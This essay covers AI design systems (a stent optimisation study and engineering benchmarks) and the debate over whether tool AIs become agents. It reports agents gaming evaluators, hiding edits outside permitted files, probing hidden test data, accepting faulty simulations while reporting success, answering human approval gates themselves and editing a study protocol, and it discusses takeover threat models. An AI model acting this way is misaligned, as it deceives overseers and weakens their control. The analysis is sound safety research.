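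OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra received one long message describing the part, the load, the ways it could change the shape, the limits, the budget and the original design's results for each crown. It had five tools, which let it run Python programs in a sandbox (an isolated computer) with no network connection, look at the images those programs drew, check design files against the rules without using any of the budget, submit up to three designs at once for simulation, and end the session. A design was a short text file that could set about 1,650 values, from the width of all the struts down to a small bump on the edge of one crown. The model had to submit its reasons and predicted results with each design.

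Ordinary code did the rest. It turned each file into a solid shape, divided it into about 37,000 elements, simulated the expansion in the commercial program Abaqus and scored the result, which took about two hours per design. The model never operated Abaqus, but it received tables of the strain in every crown and could analyse the full data in its sandbox. It was allowed 15 simulations, including one for the original design, and nobody intervened during the session.

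The best design had 32% less strain than the original. Three quarters of this reduction came from the first round, in which the model submitted three different ideas. Much longer legs between the crowns lowered the strain but left the stent too narrow inside. Wider crown tips with shorter legs increased the strain. Reshaping the edges of every crown cut the strain by 24%, and the model spent the remaining rounds refining that idea. The calls to the model cost US$19, and the run took 35 hours, mostly because of the simulations.

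The search was smaller than the figure of 1,650 values suggests. The model mostly gave whole families of crowns the same shape, so a typical design takes only 27 to 40 values to write down. An engineer normally chooses such a grouping before handing a few parameters to an optimiser, but here the model chose it.

The best design has not been tested in the slower, fuller simulation, which includes squeezing the stent onto the balloon and takes 17 to 39 hours. The design that was 14% better in that simulation came from earlier sessions, when the researchers were still building the system. Its worst spot carried 63% less damage than the original's, but a slightly larger share of its metal passed the threshold at which damage speeds up (8.6% against 7.0%), and it took about 16% more force to squeeze. The evidence for a real improvement is therefore good but modest, and all of it comes from simulation.

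Starostina and colleagues tested whether the model used the simulation results or relied mostly on a rough idea of good stent design learned from engineering text. They replayed the session up to the first round's results and let the model continue four times, twice from the real results and twice from results they had swapped between crowns. In each continuation, the model produced three designs and, for each one, named the three crowns it expected to be most strained. With the swapped results, 14 of its 18 predictions were among the five worst crowns in the false tables, and only one was among the five that were actually worst. With the real results, 12 of 18 were among the actual worst five.

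They repeated the test from a point just before the best design. In both continuations with real results, the model aimed its changes at the crowns that were actually most strained, and it did so in neither continuation with swapped results. These are too few runs for statistics, but the difference is hard to explain if the model was ignoring the data.

The model's first idea came from prior knowledge. In an early session, the researchers withheld the crown-by-crown table, and the model still proposed the same kind of change, about half as large. When they instead kept every number but replaced the physical descriptions with neutral names, the model moved a link away from a crown that the simulation's supports loaded artificially. This change gained nothing and made the stent shorten 66% more.

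### Where other optimisers keep up

Starostina and colleagues gave the same 15 simulations to Tosca, a commercial optimiser that reshapes a part by moving the points on its surface. Tosca lowered the strain by 10% at its third simulation, but no further after that. Its target was the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which kept falling until it was 39% below the start, while strain built up in small areas beside them that Tosca had to leave alone. This is the same gap between the score and the purpose as in the previous section, but in software that engineers have used for years.

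The comparison somewhat favors the language model. GPT-6 Astra optimized the deciding score directly, while Tosca optimized a proxy for it, and the researchers say an expert might get better results from Tosca with other settings. When Tosca started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single reply, it got to 20% below the original. On Tosca's bundled example, a plate with a hole where up to 26 values can be set, Tosca lowered the peak stress by 36%, and four language models beat it in 9 of 12 runs.

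The language models' advantage over Bayesian optimisation shrinks when there are few values to choose. On a single crown with four values and 12 simulations, Bayesian optimisation lowered the strain by 8.6% to 15.4%, depending on the random seed. The language-model sessions that used all their simulations lowered it by 10.1% to 22.3%. Only one of the six models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat the median Bayesian run in at least two of three sessions, which was the test the researchers had set beforehand. A dozen simulations can explore a good part of the possibilities when there are four values, but with 1,650 values a Bayesian optimiser would use up its simulations before it had a useful statistical model.

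Only one model worked on the stent, in two runs, and it started from an openly published research design. It is still unclear how much the result varies between runs, or whether a model could improve a state-of-the-art commercial stent. For each new part, someone also has to write code that translates the design file into geometry.

### Who sets up the simulation

In the stent study, people wrote the simulation, the summary of its results, the score and the limits, and checked them before first calling the model. Starostina and colleagues explain why with a smaller experiment, in which they described a simple task to six language models in plain words and asked each to write the whole study itself. The task, which has a known answer, was to shape a metal bar so that it strains as little as possible when pulled. Five of the models usually succeeded. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one of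 nine sessions. In three others it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as one with zero pulling force, and reported success.

A simulation with the wrong physics can still run and produce a plausible picture, which makes the error harder for an engineer to notice than a failure to run. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the eight best open-weight models produced, on average, simulations that did not run in 9.9% of tasks and simulations that ran but contained physical errors in 17.1%. People make such mistakes too. The best proprietary model's errors on the easier tasks were about as numerous as the human errors it exposed in the test's own questions and answers.

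Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, followed a researcher with no experience in the field who used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in a hot furnace. In one version of the simulation, an inverted formula for gas density made the carbon cover the surface about 200 times too fast. The simulation still converged, and its mass balance was nearly perfect. When the researcher questioned the result, the assistant, Claude Opus 4.6, defended it with a plausible argument about reaction speeds, then with a more detailed version of that argument. In another run, GPT wrote a gas speed of 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45, and nobody noticed for 13 more prompts.

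This is a single case involving models that have since been replaced, but it is worrying because asking the assistant to check its own work made the error harder to find. The researcher caught such errors by setting a numerical test for each stage in advance and calculating the expected answer separately. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) recommends a similar division of work, in which the language model interprets the request and fixed code does the parts that need no judgement.

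MechFoundry instead gives the set-up to an AI agent. From an input as short as "a park bench", Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code writes a brief on how people use the object, where it is held and how large the loads are. Other programs generate a shape and divide it into parts, and a second language model proposes supports, loads and materials for them. For a hammer, the system assigned steel to the head and wood to the handle. Luo and colleagues ran it on 50 objects, which took an average of 6.5 minutes and US$1.30 each, whereas an engineer would need hours or days.

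The procedure stops at six approval gates, which cover the shape, the size, where the supports and loads go, how large they are, the material and the solver settings. The gates were built for a person using a web page, but Claude Code answered all of them in the 50 runs, even when the proposals were based on its own brief. It looks at a picture of each result before accepting it and can reject a bad shape. But the approvals in the log are no longer evidence that a person looked at the analysis.

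The calculation was fairly accurate. For a typical object, the displacements differed by about 5% from those of conventional simulations. It is much less clear whether the agent set up the right problem. The two panels of AI reviewers agreed poorly, and both gave a high grade to the supports and loads in only 24 of the 50 objects and to the materials in only 19. Even these grades are weak evidence, and no human expert assessed the analyses.

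### From a written brief to a finished assembly

The stent model started from a working design, but the agents in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) had to produce a complete design from a written brief. The paper's benchmark, Hephaestus-CCX, has 50 briefs taken from patents, engineering standards, supplier datasheets and student competitions. One brief is for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, which must be built from steel tube of a given size and survive several impacts and a rollover. A design passes only if it meets every requirement, such as the frame's limits on tube stress and on bending near the driver's helmet.

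Four models, each run at two settings, made 400 first attempts in total, and none passed. After one round of feedback from the simulation, one in 400 did. In a longer run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each of 50 briefs. It passed 9 and met 60.5% of the individual requirements on average. The feedback helped most when it became specific. For the first six attempts, the reports mostly listed which requirements had failed. Results improved sharply when later reports added by how much and under which load.

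These were leading models in the spring of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. The results are still a useful contrast with the stent task, where GPT-6 Astra worked within a geometry that people had prepared and was scored in a way that rewarded partial progress. The Hephaestus-CCX agents had to invent the parts, make them fit together, and label them so that the simulation would apply each load in the right place.

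That last requirement affects what a pass means. Some of the nine successes involved real engineering, such as adding bracing to a steel column. Three were designs that already had mostly the right physics and had failed because their files lacked labels or mass entries, which the agent then filled in. Those passes are legitimate, but they show that the benchmark tests whether the files are complete as well as whether the engineering is sound.

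### Gaming the simulation

Language models also find designs that exploit the evaluator. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), researchers used a language model to search for better solar-panel structures. The designs from the first runs scored extremely high but broke the laws of physics. Some had tiers floating in the air, and others exploited the coarse steps in the optics simulator. The researchers inspected the results with the help of an AI coding agent, changed the score or the simulator to rule out each trick, and ran the search again, which works only for tricks that somebody recognises.

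*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) describes a test environment in which agents design neutron instruments, which direct beams of neutrons at a sample to study its structure. The agents have 22 tools and no general access to the computer, and a physical simulation grades their designs. Ding and Do found nine ways to score without designing anything. In one case, reinforcement learning had raised a small language model's score from 18.0% to 98.7%, but a simple rule they wrote, with no AI in it, passed 96.3% of the time by copying two limits out of the question. On a later set of tasks hardened against such shortcuts, frontier models solved 98–99% of the first hundred problems. Those problems involve only two or three numbers in a fixed layout, but the models did have to get the physics right.

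In an early trial of the same project, agents in 4 of 7 runs fetched the file containing the reference design. They did not bypass any restrictions, because the designers had left the file accessible through ordinary tools that the agents had permission to use. After Ding and Do blocked the examples and restricted the agents to their own folders, no agent obtained a reference.

In *OWE-Bench* (2026), AI reviewers read all 2,912 trials of 14 models on long engineering tasks, and people checked each flagged case. This process found 38 trials (1.3%) in which an agent pursued the score without doing the intended work. One agent edited the program that collected its changes, to hide those it had made outside the permitted files. Another tried to work out the hidden test data by guessing the numbers used to generate it. Several returned a stored public model instead of their own design. Tampering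 with the grader never raised a score, because the real grader ran from a separate copy. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) similarly uses a fixed evaluator for its 47 engineering tasks, so an agent cannot report its own score.

A rate of 1.3% is low, but the reviewers may have missed some cases, and the test had a well-protected grader. An engineer who lets an agent write the simulation, run it and summarise the result has no separate copy to check it against. In *PRBench* (2026), where agents try to reproduce physics papers, one agent wrote code that ran without errors but produced no output. Agents in the benchmark typically accepted faulty results as valid, and in the worst cases made results up.

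The stent study closed some of these routes in advance. Two of the model's proposals in early sessions lengthened the stent, which reduces its percentage shortening without improving anything, so the researchers set the shortening limit in millimetres. They also counted every failed simulation against the budget and fixed the scoring method before the first call. But in one session of the single-crown experiment, Qwen 3.5 edited the study's protocol after an AI critic raised a mistaken objection to it. The researchers excluded that session from the comparison and added an instruction to later sessions not to edit the protocol.

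### Planning that ends in a file

The three systems get similar answers on the four senses of "non-agentic".

| System | No access beyond its output? | No goals of its own? | A person decides each step? | Narrow domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stent study | Yes, apart from its budget of simulations | Doubtful | No | The task, yes; the model, no |
| MechFoundry | Depends on the permissions of the computer it runs on | Doubtful | No; an AI agent answers the approval gates | The analysis, yes; the models, no |
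| Hephaestus-CCX agents | Largely; each attempt has an isolated workspace | Doubtful | No | The task, yes; the models, no |

The language model's goals are uncertain for the same reason a chatbot's are. The objective covers only the designs, but the model's other training may have given it goals that we couldn't detect from a good stent design.

All three systems also fit the definition of an agent. The planning is clearest in *WingBench* (2026), in which agents search for better aircraft wings using a surrogate and a limited number of full simulations. One agent first tried a wing swept back by 47.7 degrees, for which the surrogate predicted a lift-to-drag ratio of 20.6. The design failed a check before the simulation could run. The agent reduced the sweep to 37.1 degrees and added its own estimate of whether a design would pass the check. This time the simulation ran and gave a ratio of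 16.0, compared with the surrogate's prediction of 18.3. In the same benchmark, an agent also chose a wing on which two surrogates disagreed, to test them against each other. Choosing a step for the information it will provide is planning, even if these plans did not work very well.

A system can plan over many steps and still be a design tool, because a design tool is defined by what it produces. GPT-6 Astra made 38 tool calls over 35 hours, forming hypotheses, testing them and revising them. Those calls could reach only the sandbox, the design checks and a fixed allowance of simulations, and the session produced one design file and a summary. If an engineer had deleted both, only the session's records and the charge for running it would have remained. This matters a good deal for the takeover argument, because a plan carried out entirely in a simulation of a stent gives the system no way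 to acquire money or resist being switched off.

However, this safety comes from a different place than in the bracket software. If someone connected the bracket program to the internet, it would still only remove metal from a block, because that is all it can do. GPT-6 Astra is a general model that can write emails and software as well as stent designs. What confines it is the list of five tools and the sandbox around them, and it would need no retraining to use others. These additions would end the confinement:

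- Internet access would let the model look up published stents and test data, which would probably improve its designs. It could also copy someone else's design and present it as its own, send files out, or contact people.
- With a purchasing account, it could order samples from a laser-cutting firm. People outside the project would then be acting on its instructions, perhaps before any engineer had read the design.
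- Control of a laser cutter or a 3D printer would remove the step at which a person decides whether to make the thing at all.
- Control of a laboratory would let it replace the simulation with physical tests. This would be valuable, because it would correct the simulation's errors. It would also put the search back in contact with the real world, as in Layzell's experiment, with a far more capable searcher. Ding and Do note that language-model agents already operate beamlines, the stations where scientists direct X-rays or neutrons at samples.

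Running the output can have the same effect when the design is itself software, such as the control code for a machine.

Control over the evaluator is different because it would not give the model access to the outside world. When the session ended, GPT-6 Astra listed changes it would have made if it could, including curved links and legs of independent width. It would also have refined the simulation's mesh and varied the supports to check its results. These are reasonable requests, and in earlier sessions the researchers had extended the design options whenever the model requested something it could not express. But a model that can change the mesh and supports can also change its own score, so the engineer would need a second simulation that the model cannot change.

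## Why design tools tend to be turned into agents

As models grow stronger, engineers will have more to gain from lifting the limits placed on GPT-6 Astra in the stent study. People have argued since 2011 about whether AI systems that only give advice will stay that way, and the person who started the argument saw no reason why they wouldn't.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which he was assessing as a charity for GiveWell. The institute studied how to make advanced AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the part about tools, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objected that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the user change the settings and ask again if she dislikes it. He thought a generally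 intelligent AI could work the same way, and that it would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

### One line of pseudocode

Karnofsky had already sketched such a program in 2011, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the institute's work important. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published the exchange. In simplified form, the program is:

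```
1  score = scoring rule built from the user's request
2  for each action on a list of possible actions:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      value = score(outcome)
5      if value is the highest so far, remember this action
6  report(best action)
```

Line 1 turns the request into a way of scoring outcomes, and Karnofsky assumed it would understand what people mean as well as a human does. Line 2 goes through a fixed list of actions. For each action, line 3 uses a fixed body of data, larger than any person could process, to predict what would happen if somebody took it. Lines 4 and 5 score that prediction and keep the best action so far. Line 6 displays the best action much as Google Maps displays a route, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions. Karnofsky thought only line 3 needed abilities beyond those of the people and computers of 2011.

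This is the same search as in the bracket software, except that the candidates are actions instead of shapes and the evaluator predicts the future of the world instead of the stress in a block of metal. A programmer could make it an agent by replacing "report" in line 6 with "execute". Karnofsky described this difference in 2012 and thought it was good news, because wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose the version that only reports. He added that such a program has no overall goal, so nobody should expect it to deceive the user.

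Tallinn had already drawn the opposite conclusion. He asked Karnofsky whether it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop, a few lines of code that repeatedly call the predictor and act on each answer. His example was a loop that keeps asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He said that a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person, although he thought the arguments that it would find a way around this limit were probably right. His reservation is weaker now that a program can buy things and hire people online.

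Tallinn also expected competition to push people toward the loop. If several groups owned such planners, each would want to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but doubted that it mattered much. He was more afraid of the tool's user than of the tool turning into an agent. He expected the first unscrupulous owner to use the planner to design weapons and take control of the world, and thought this owner would be the last person to let it act freely.

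By the end, Tallinn had restated Karnofsky's position as three claims: the first general AI will be a tool, its calculations will have no side effects, and nobody will use it to build an agent. He put the probability that all three hold below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said this was close enough to his position, though not exactly it. Karnofsky's confidence came largely from how people had used software up to then. He wrote that people connect a program to the world only when they are very confident that doing so is safe, and he called hooking Google Maps up to a car "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was wrong about the temptation, because several companies now carry paying passengers in driverless taxis, but they did spend years testing the cars first, as he would have predicted.

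### What the planner has to compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). His main complaint was that the pseudocode is short because it leaves out everything difficult.

Line 2 can't be carried out literally, because no program can go through all possible actions. Even a route planner does not check all routes. Yudkowsky would have started a route planner with A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the distance left. Faster versions return a route that is at most some known factor longer than the best. The result therefore depends on the search method as well as on the score.

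Yudkowsky uses Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search can be. A program can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns will do, so lines 3 to 5 are easy. It still took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Running ordinary human planning on a faster machine would not have produced these solutions. People had to study the structure of the puzzle and write new kinds of program. A planner that outdid them would also have to do original research and write its own code, not just look up scores in a table. Yudkowsky counted four components whose workings Karnofsky had not explained: how the system understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it picks the plans worth considering, and how it explains its choice.

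The explanation in line 6 is supposed to keep the user in charge, but some plans are too complex for the user to check. If someone asks a chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no one can tell by reading it whether the protein will fold as intended. The user must either trust the plan without being able to check it or not use it.

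The protein example is weaker than it was in 2012 because biologists can now run the sequence through a separate structure predictor. They could always make the protein and test it. Engineers check brackets and stents in much the same way. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore weaker for designs, which people can test before relying on them, than for plans about markets, governments or wars, which can often be properly tested only by carrying them out.

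A programmer might respond by requiring plans that the user can understand. Yudkowsky argued that this makes things worse, because the program would then choose its explanations by their effect on the user's mind. If the score counts only how good the final result is, a false explanation that leads the user to a better result will score higher than a true one. If it counts how accurate the user's beliefs are, the program may favour predictions that come true because people believe them. Neither problem requires the program to have any goal about the world. Scoring designs by whether reviewers approve them has the same fault.

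Karnofsky answered this in a comment below the reply. He proposed using an approximation of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, as a tool. The program would compute the best policy and print it by a fixed procedure that nobody scores for its effect on the reader. People would question the program about the policy's consequences, adjust it until the policy looked safe, and carry the policy out by other means. A fixed printing procedure removes the incentive to mislead, but nothing then makes the output readable, which was also the problem with Deep Blue's tree. Yudkowsky also objected that AIXI scores only its own sensory inputs, and that nobody knew how to make such a system aim at anything outside them.

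In the last step of Karnofsky's procedure, after people had repeated the cycle often enough to trust the policies, he wrote that "more automation may be called for". In his 2012 critique, he also allowed programmers to skip human review of data collection once it had proved unnecessary. So the best-known defender of tool AI saw tool mode partly as a stage of testing on the way to more autonomous systems.

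Yudkowsky argued that making an advice-only planner safe takes most of the same work as making an agent safe, and that nobody should treat such a planner as the obvious answer. He allowed, however, that it might turn out to be the best design. He thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human planner without letting it improve itself, and agreed that this would remove one part of the problem. He also admitted that he had tried to say precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion, and had made little progress.

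He also objected to Karnofsky's reading of history, arguing that most software acts without its user's approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that require their approval because those are the ones they see. For other programs, programmers have usually decided that human advice adds too little to be worth getting.

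### People are slow

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* turned this remark into a general argument and added a separate one. The title is a joke about competition, and neither argument depends on tools wanting anything.

His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. When a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better algorithms can at most double its speed. As the software improves, the human accounts for a larger share of the remaining time, and the relative gain from removing her grows. For example, the bracket software produces about one iteration a minute. If an engineer spent ten minutes approving each one, the cycle would take 11 minutes. Infinitely fast software would shorten it only to ten minutes, while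 removing the engineer would shorten it to one.

Besides slowing a tool down, a human operator can make its results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly chose between moves that the program suggested. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. He adds that supervisors lose the skills they need to supervise, like drivers who follow their navigation without looking at the road. Customers also want results, just as someone who asks for directions would usually prefer to reach her destination without driving.

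This explains why engineers long ago stopped approving each step inside the design loop. After the loop, however, Amdahl's law often implies that removing the human would save little time. If machining and testing a spacecraft bracket take four working weeks and the engineer spends an hour deciding whether to make it, removing her saves well under 1% of the time. In the stent study, ten minutes of human review after each of the 15 simulations would have added two and a half hours to a 35-hour run, provided a reviewer was available day and night. The pressure to remove the human is much stronger when the design is software, because new control code can go into use seconds after it is written. Automated laboratories and factories would extend this pressure to physical designs by shortening every step except the human's decision.

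A person who would only weaken a strong chess program's play may still improve an engineering design. The rules of chess determine exactly who won, but engineering scores leave things out, and people can catch what is missing, as they did with the drooping cars.

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and unusual circumstances may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. But he expects the pressure to remain and people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse.

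### Choosing what to compute

Gwern's other argument, which he considered more important, is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, including at the tasks people want tools for.

Gwern gives a short proof that an agent's best possible result is at least as good as a tool's. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so everything a tool can do is also open to the agent. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time for its exploration to pay off. A larger set of options is also harder to search, and a search with more candidates finds more of the evaluator's mistakes. The proof compares only how well the two systems do the task, not what else they do, so it does not address safety.

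Gwern's longer argument is that learning and reasoning consist largely of decisions. Suppose an engineer wants to find the load at which a joint fails, to the nearest newton, and knows only that it is below 1,000 newtons. Testing at random loads would take on the order of 1,000 tests. If she instead tests halfway between the highest load that held and the lowest that failed, each test halves the range, and ten are enough. Gwern cites theoretical results in which the number of examples a learner needs similarly falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

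He finds the same advantage at every level of a neural network:

- While computing an answer, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep working.
- During training, a program can choose the next examples and the size of each adjustment.
- Before training, a program can search for a better network design.
- Outside the computer, a system can run experiments and learn from the results.

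AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned by predicting the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had contained. For a robot arm learning to grip objects, by contrast, a dataset of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that could only study that dataset would have nothing to learn from.

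Gwern also lists drawbacks of such systems, which are harder to build, sometimes need more data and usually need more computation to train. A smaller caution comes from the stent study, where the language models did little better than Bayesian optimisation when there were few variables and few simulations were allowed.

But the argument shows less about design tools than its title suggests, because most of these "actions" happen inside the computer. Bayesian optimisation chooses which design to simulate next, so by Gwern's standard it is already somewhat agentic, yet nobody worries that it will take over the world. AlphaGo's self-play took place on a simulated board. Of the items on the list, only experiments require access to the outside world. The argument gives engineers a strong reason to let a system plan its own search, but a much weaker one to give it a browser or a bank account.

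The more a simulation leaves out, the more reason engineers have to let a design system run physical tests. Go can be simulated perfectly. Karnofsky argued to Tallinn in 2011 that trial and error can produce a superhuman chess program, but that general intelligence would need a simulation of the whole world. Engineering falls between board games and general intelligence in how completely it can be simulated.

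### When the best plan is to let the planner act

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that the suggestion to turn a tool into an agent might come from the tool. When someone asks a planner for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the planner, which is clever, fast and already running. For almost any goal, Armstrong argued, the best plan will be to turn the planner into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the planner, the better this plan becomes. This doesn't have to be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan could lead people to consult the planner so often, and follow it so regularly, that it is an agent in practice.

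One commenter replied that a tool does nothing by default. If asked to make a million paperclips and stop, it would not create an agent that goes on making them, because that would break the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that stopping the calculation does not limit what happens afterwards. A program can propose a plan that creates an agent and then stop as instructed. Another commenter thought the scenario too vague to assess without a description of the system.

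Whether Armstrong is right about a particular tool depends on the list of possible actions in line 2 of the pseudocode. The bracket software's list contains only arrangements of metal, so the software can never recommend that it be given control of the milling machine. A general language model has no such limit. Asked how to speed up a factory's design work, it might well recommend connecting itself to the factory's test equipment, and this might be good advice. The engineer could refuse, but an honest recommendation that saves money is hard to turn down, so Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on deception. He adds that a planner with certain preferences might conceal this part of the plan, but that assumes the tool has preferences about the world, which its defenders deny.

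### One forklift and many drivers

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that intelligence and agency need not grow together. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares intelligence with strength. A champion weightlifter is far stronger than he is, but he would beat her with a forklift, so he treats strength as a property of the person and the machine together. He argues that a language model trained to predict the next word is a forklift for intelligence. Developers use the vast majority of the computation for prediction, which gives the model no goals. They or their customers can then turn it into an agent with comparatively little extra training, or just with a prompt.

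Barak does not deny that people will build agents. But if he is right, each agent will get most of its ability from a model that many other agents also use, which makes a world of many competing agents more likely than a world with one dominant agent. He adds that such a world might not be safer. His view also weakens Gwern's second argument, since it implies that intelligence comes from static data and that the ability to act is a fairly small addition made late.

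Companies have changed how they train models since then. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers got from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by scaling up next-word prediction about a million-fold, but they now take a model trained this way and give it large amounts of reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all its gains over 18 months came from the later training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, describes the same shift at Scale AI, which sells training data to the leading developers. Scale AI earns money from this kind of work, but its account matches the others.

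These reports count against Barak's claim that prediction supplies nearly all of the ability, and they support Gwern's argument about intelligence. Models became much better at hard problems when developers trained them on the results of their own attempts. This matters for safety because the training that makes a model more capable now also teaches it to pursue a task to the end. Part of Barak's case still stands. One base model carried three generations of products, reinforcement learning is very inefficient according to the Oxford group, and SemiAnalysis expects prediction training to start delivering gains again. Developers can also train a model by reinforcement and then release it without tools. A separate question is whether a system trained in some other way could be as capable without acquiring goals, as LawZero hopes its Scientist AI will be.

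### Services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave the most developed alternative to Gwern's view. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described how a collection of AI services could be generally intelligent even if no single service was. One service translates, another designs circuits, another tests them, and some develop new services. Improved services could then speed up AI research by helping to produce the next set, without any program rewriting itself. Drexler saw no job that needed a single agent with its own goals.

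Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) describes how such an arrangement would carry out a large project, modelled on the way people organised the flights to the Moon. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise each other's. People choose between the plans, with advice from other systems. Specialised systems each carry out a limited task within a fixed budget, others monitor the work, and the results go back to the planners. Drexler argues that a system whose task has a deadline and a budget has little reason to gather resources or resist being switched off, because finishing well means using fewer resources. Critics and monitors with opposing roles make it hard for the systems to conspire. Because the safety comes from this structure, Drexler can say in his essay series *AI Prospects* that people need not trust systems smarter than themselves.

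In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) attributes the intuition that AI systems want things to people's experience with evolved intelligence. Every intelligence people knew before had evolved, and animals that did not try to survive left no descendants, whereas developers select models for doing tasks well. In the 2026 essay, he accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unlimited goal would seek resources and protect itself, but says that high ability does not require anyone to build such a system. He also lists deceptive models and human misuse among the remaining risks.

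The main objection to the 2019 picture is that companies trained a few general models and adapted them, rather than building a separate system for each job, because this was cheaper. If training a specialised system from scratch costs 20 units per task, while a general model costs 100 units once and 1 unit for each adaptation, the general model is cheaper overall from the sixth task on. Almost everything else is then cheap to automate. Drexler has accepted that language models put broad abilities into one system, that this weakens part of his case, and that general agents now look easier to build than he had thought.

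The objection does not refute the rest of his view. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so companies still have reason to make smaller versions of general models for particular jobs, and the same model can serve as planner in one place and critic in another. But this affects his argument about conspiracy, because a planner, critic and monitor that all descend from one base model may share its blind spots, and the reviewer that should catch an error may be the one most likely to make it.

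Amdahl's law applies to Drexler's structure too. People choose between the plans, so they become the slowest part as every other part gets faster. A company in a hurry could let the advisers choose instead. Drexler expects people to build dangerous agents, perhaps easily, and says only that they do not need to. Gwern's economic argument is about what competition will make people do, so both could be right.

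### How far this had gone by late 2026

Two sets of measurements from November 2026 bear on the dispute. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The tasks mostly involve software, and METR estimated that their length was doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's figures cover research that its staff delegate to agents. In October the agents finished, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used US$2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

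METR's result mainly supports the economic argument. If an agent had to stop for approval after every 15 minutes' worth of human work, it would stop more than 100 times in a 27-hour task, and the person approving would have time for little else. The result provides almost no evidence about whether acting makes a system more intelligent, because METR compared models with people and with one another, not the same model with and without the ability to act.

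OpenAI's figures are more direct evidence for the same argument, since the company is paying heavily to delegate work when its researchers could have asked for advice instead. Delegation is still held back by agents' failures. They failed at more than half of those tasks, and three quarters of the time at one important kind, so researchers have to check the work. The evidence for Gwern's argument about intelligence comes from the training reports, which show models learning from attempts at tasks, mostly inside computers. This is narrower than learning by acting in the world.

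Some of this evidence also supports Drexler's view. A researcher who hands an agent a three-hour task with a clear end is using a service, and OpenAI is speeding up AI research with many such tasks, without a program that rewrites itself. Longer tasks fit his structure less well. In that structure, separate systems plan, choose and carry out the work, and people decide between the plans. An agent that completes a 27-hour task has made plans, chosen between them and carried them out itself, dozens of times, before anyone looks at the result.

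## Whether a powerful design system can be trained without goals of its own

Suppose an engineer resists this pressure and keeps her design system in a sandbox, with no browser or bank account. This limits what the system can do, but it might still have a goal of its own. Most specifications allow many designs that pass every test, and a system with a goal about the world could return whichever passing design served that goal. For example, it could write factory control code that meets the specification but contains a weakness it could use later, and the engineer would see only that the code passed.

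A system could acquire goals during training in at least three ways. It may pick them up by imitating people, who have goals. Rewarding it for outcomes may teach it to pursue them, and training it on long tasks may teach it to persist despite obstacles. The table shows how far each of these applies to three ways of building a strong design system.

| Design system | Imitating people | Rewards for outcomes | Long tasks |
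|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model trained on physical data | No | At most, scores for designs | Rarely |
| General language model confined to a design loop | Yes, through human text | Yes, in later training | Yes, and they are getting longer |
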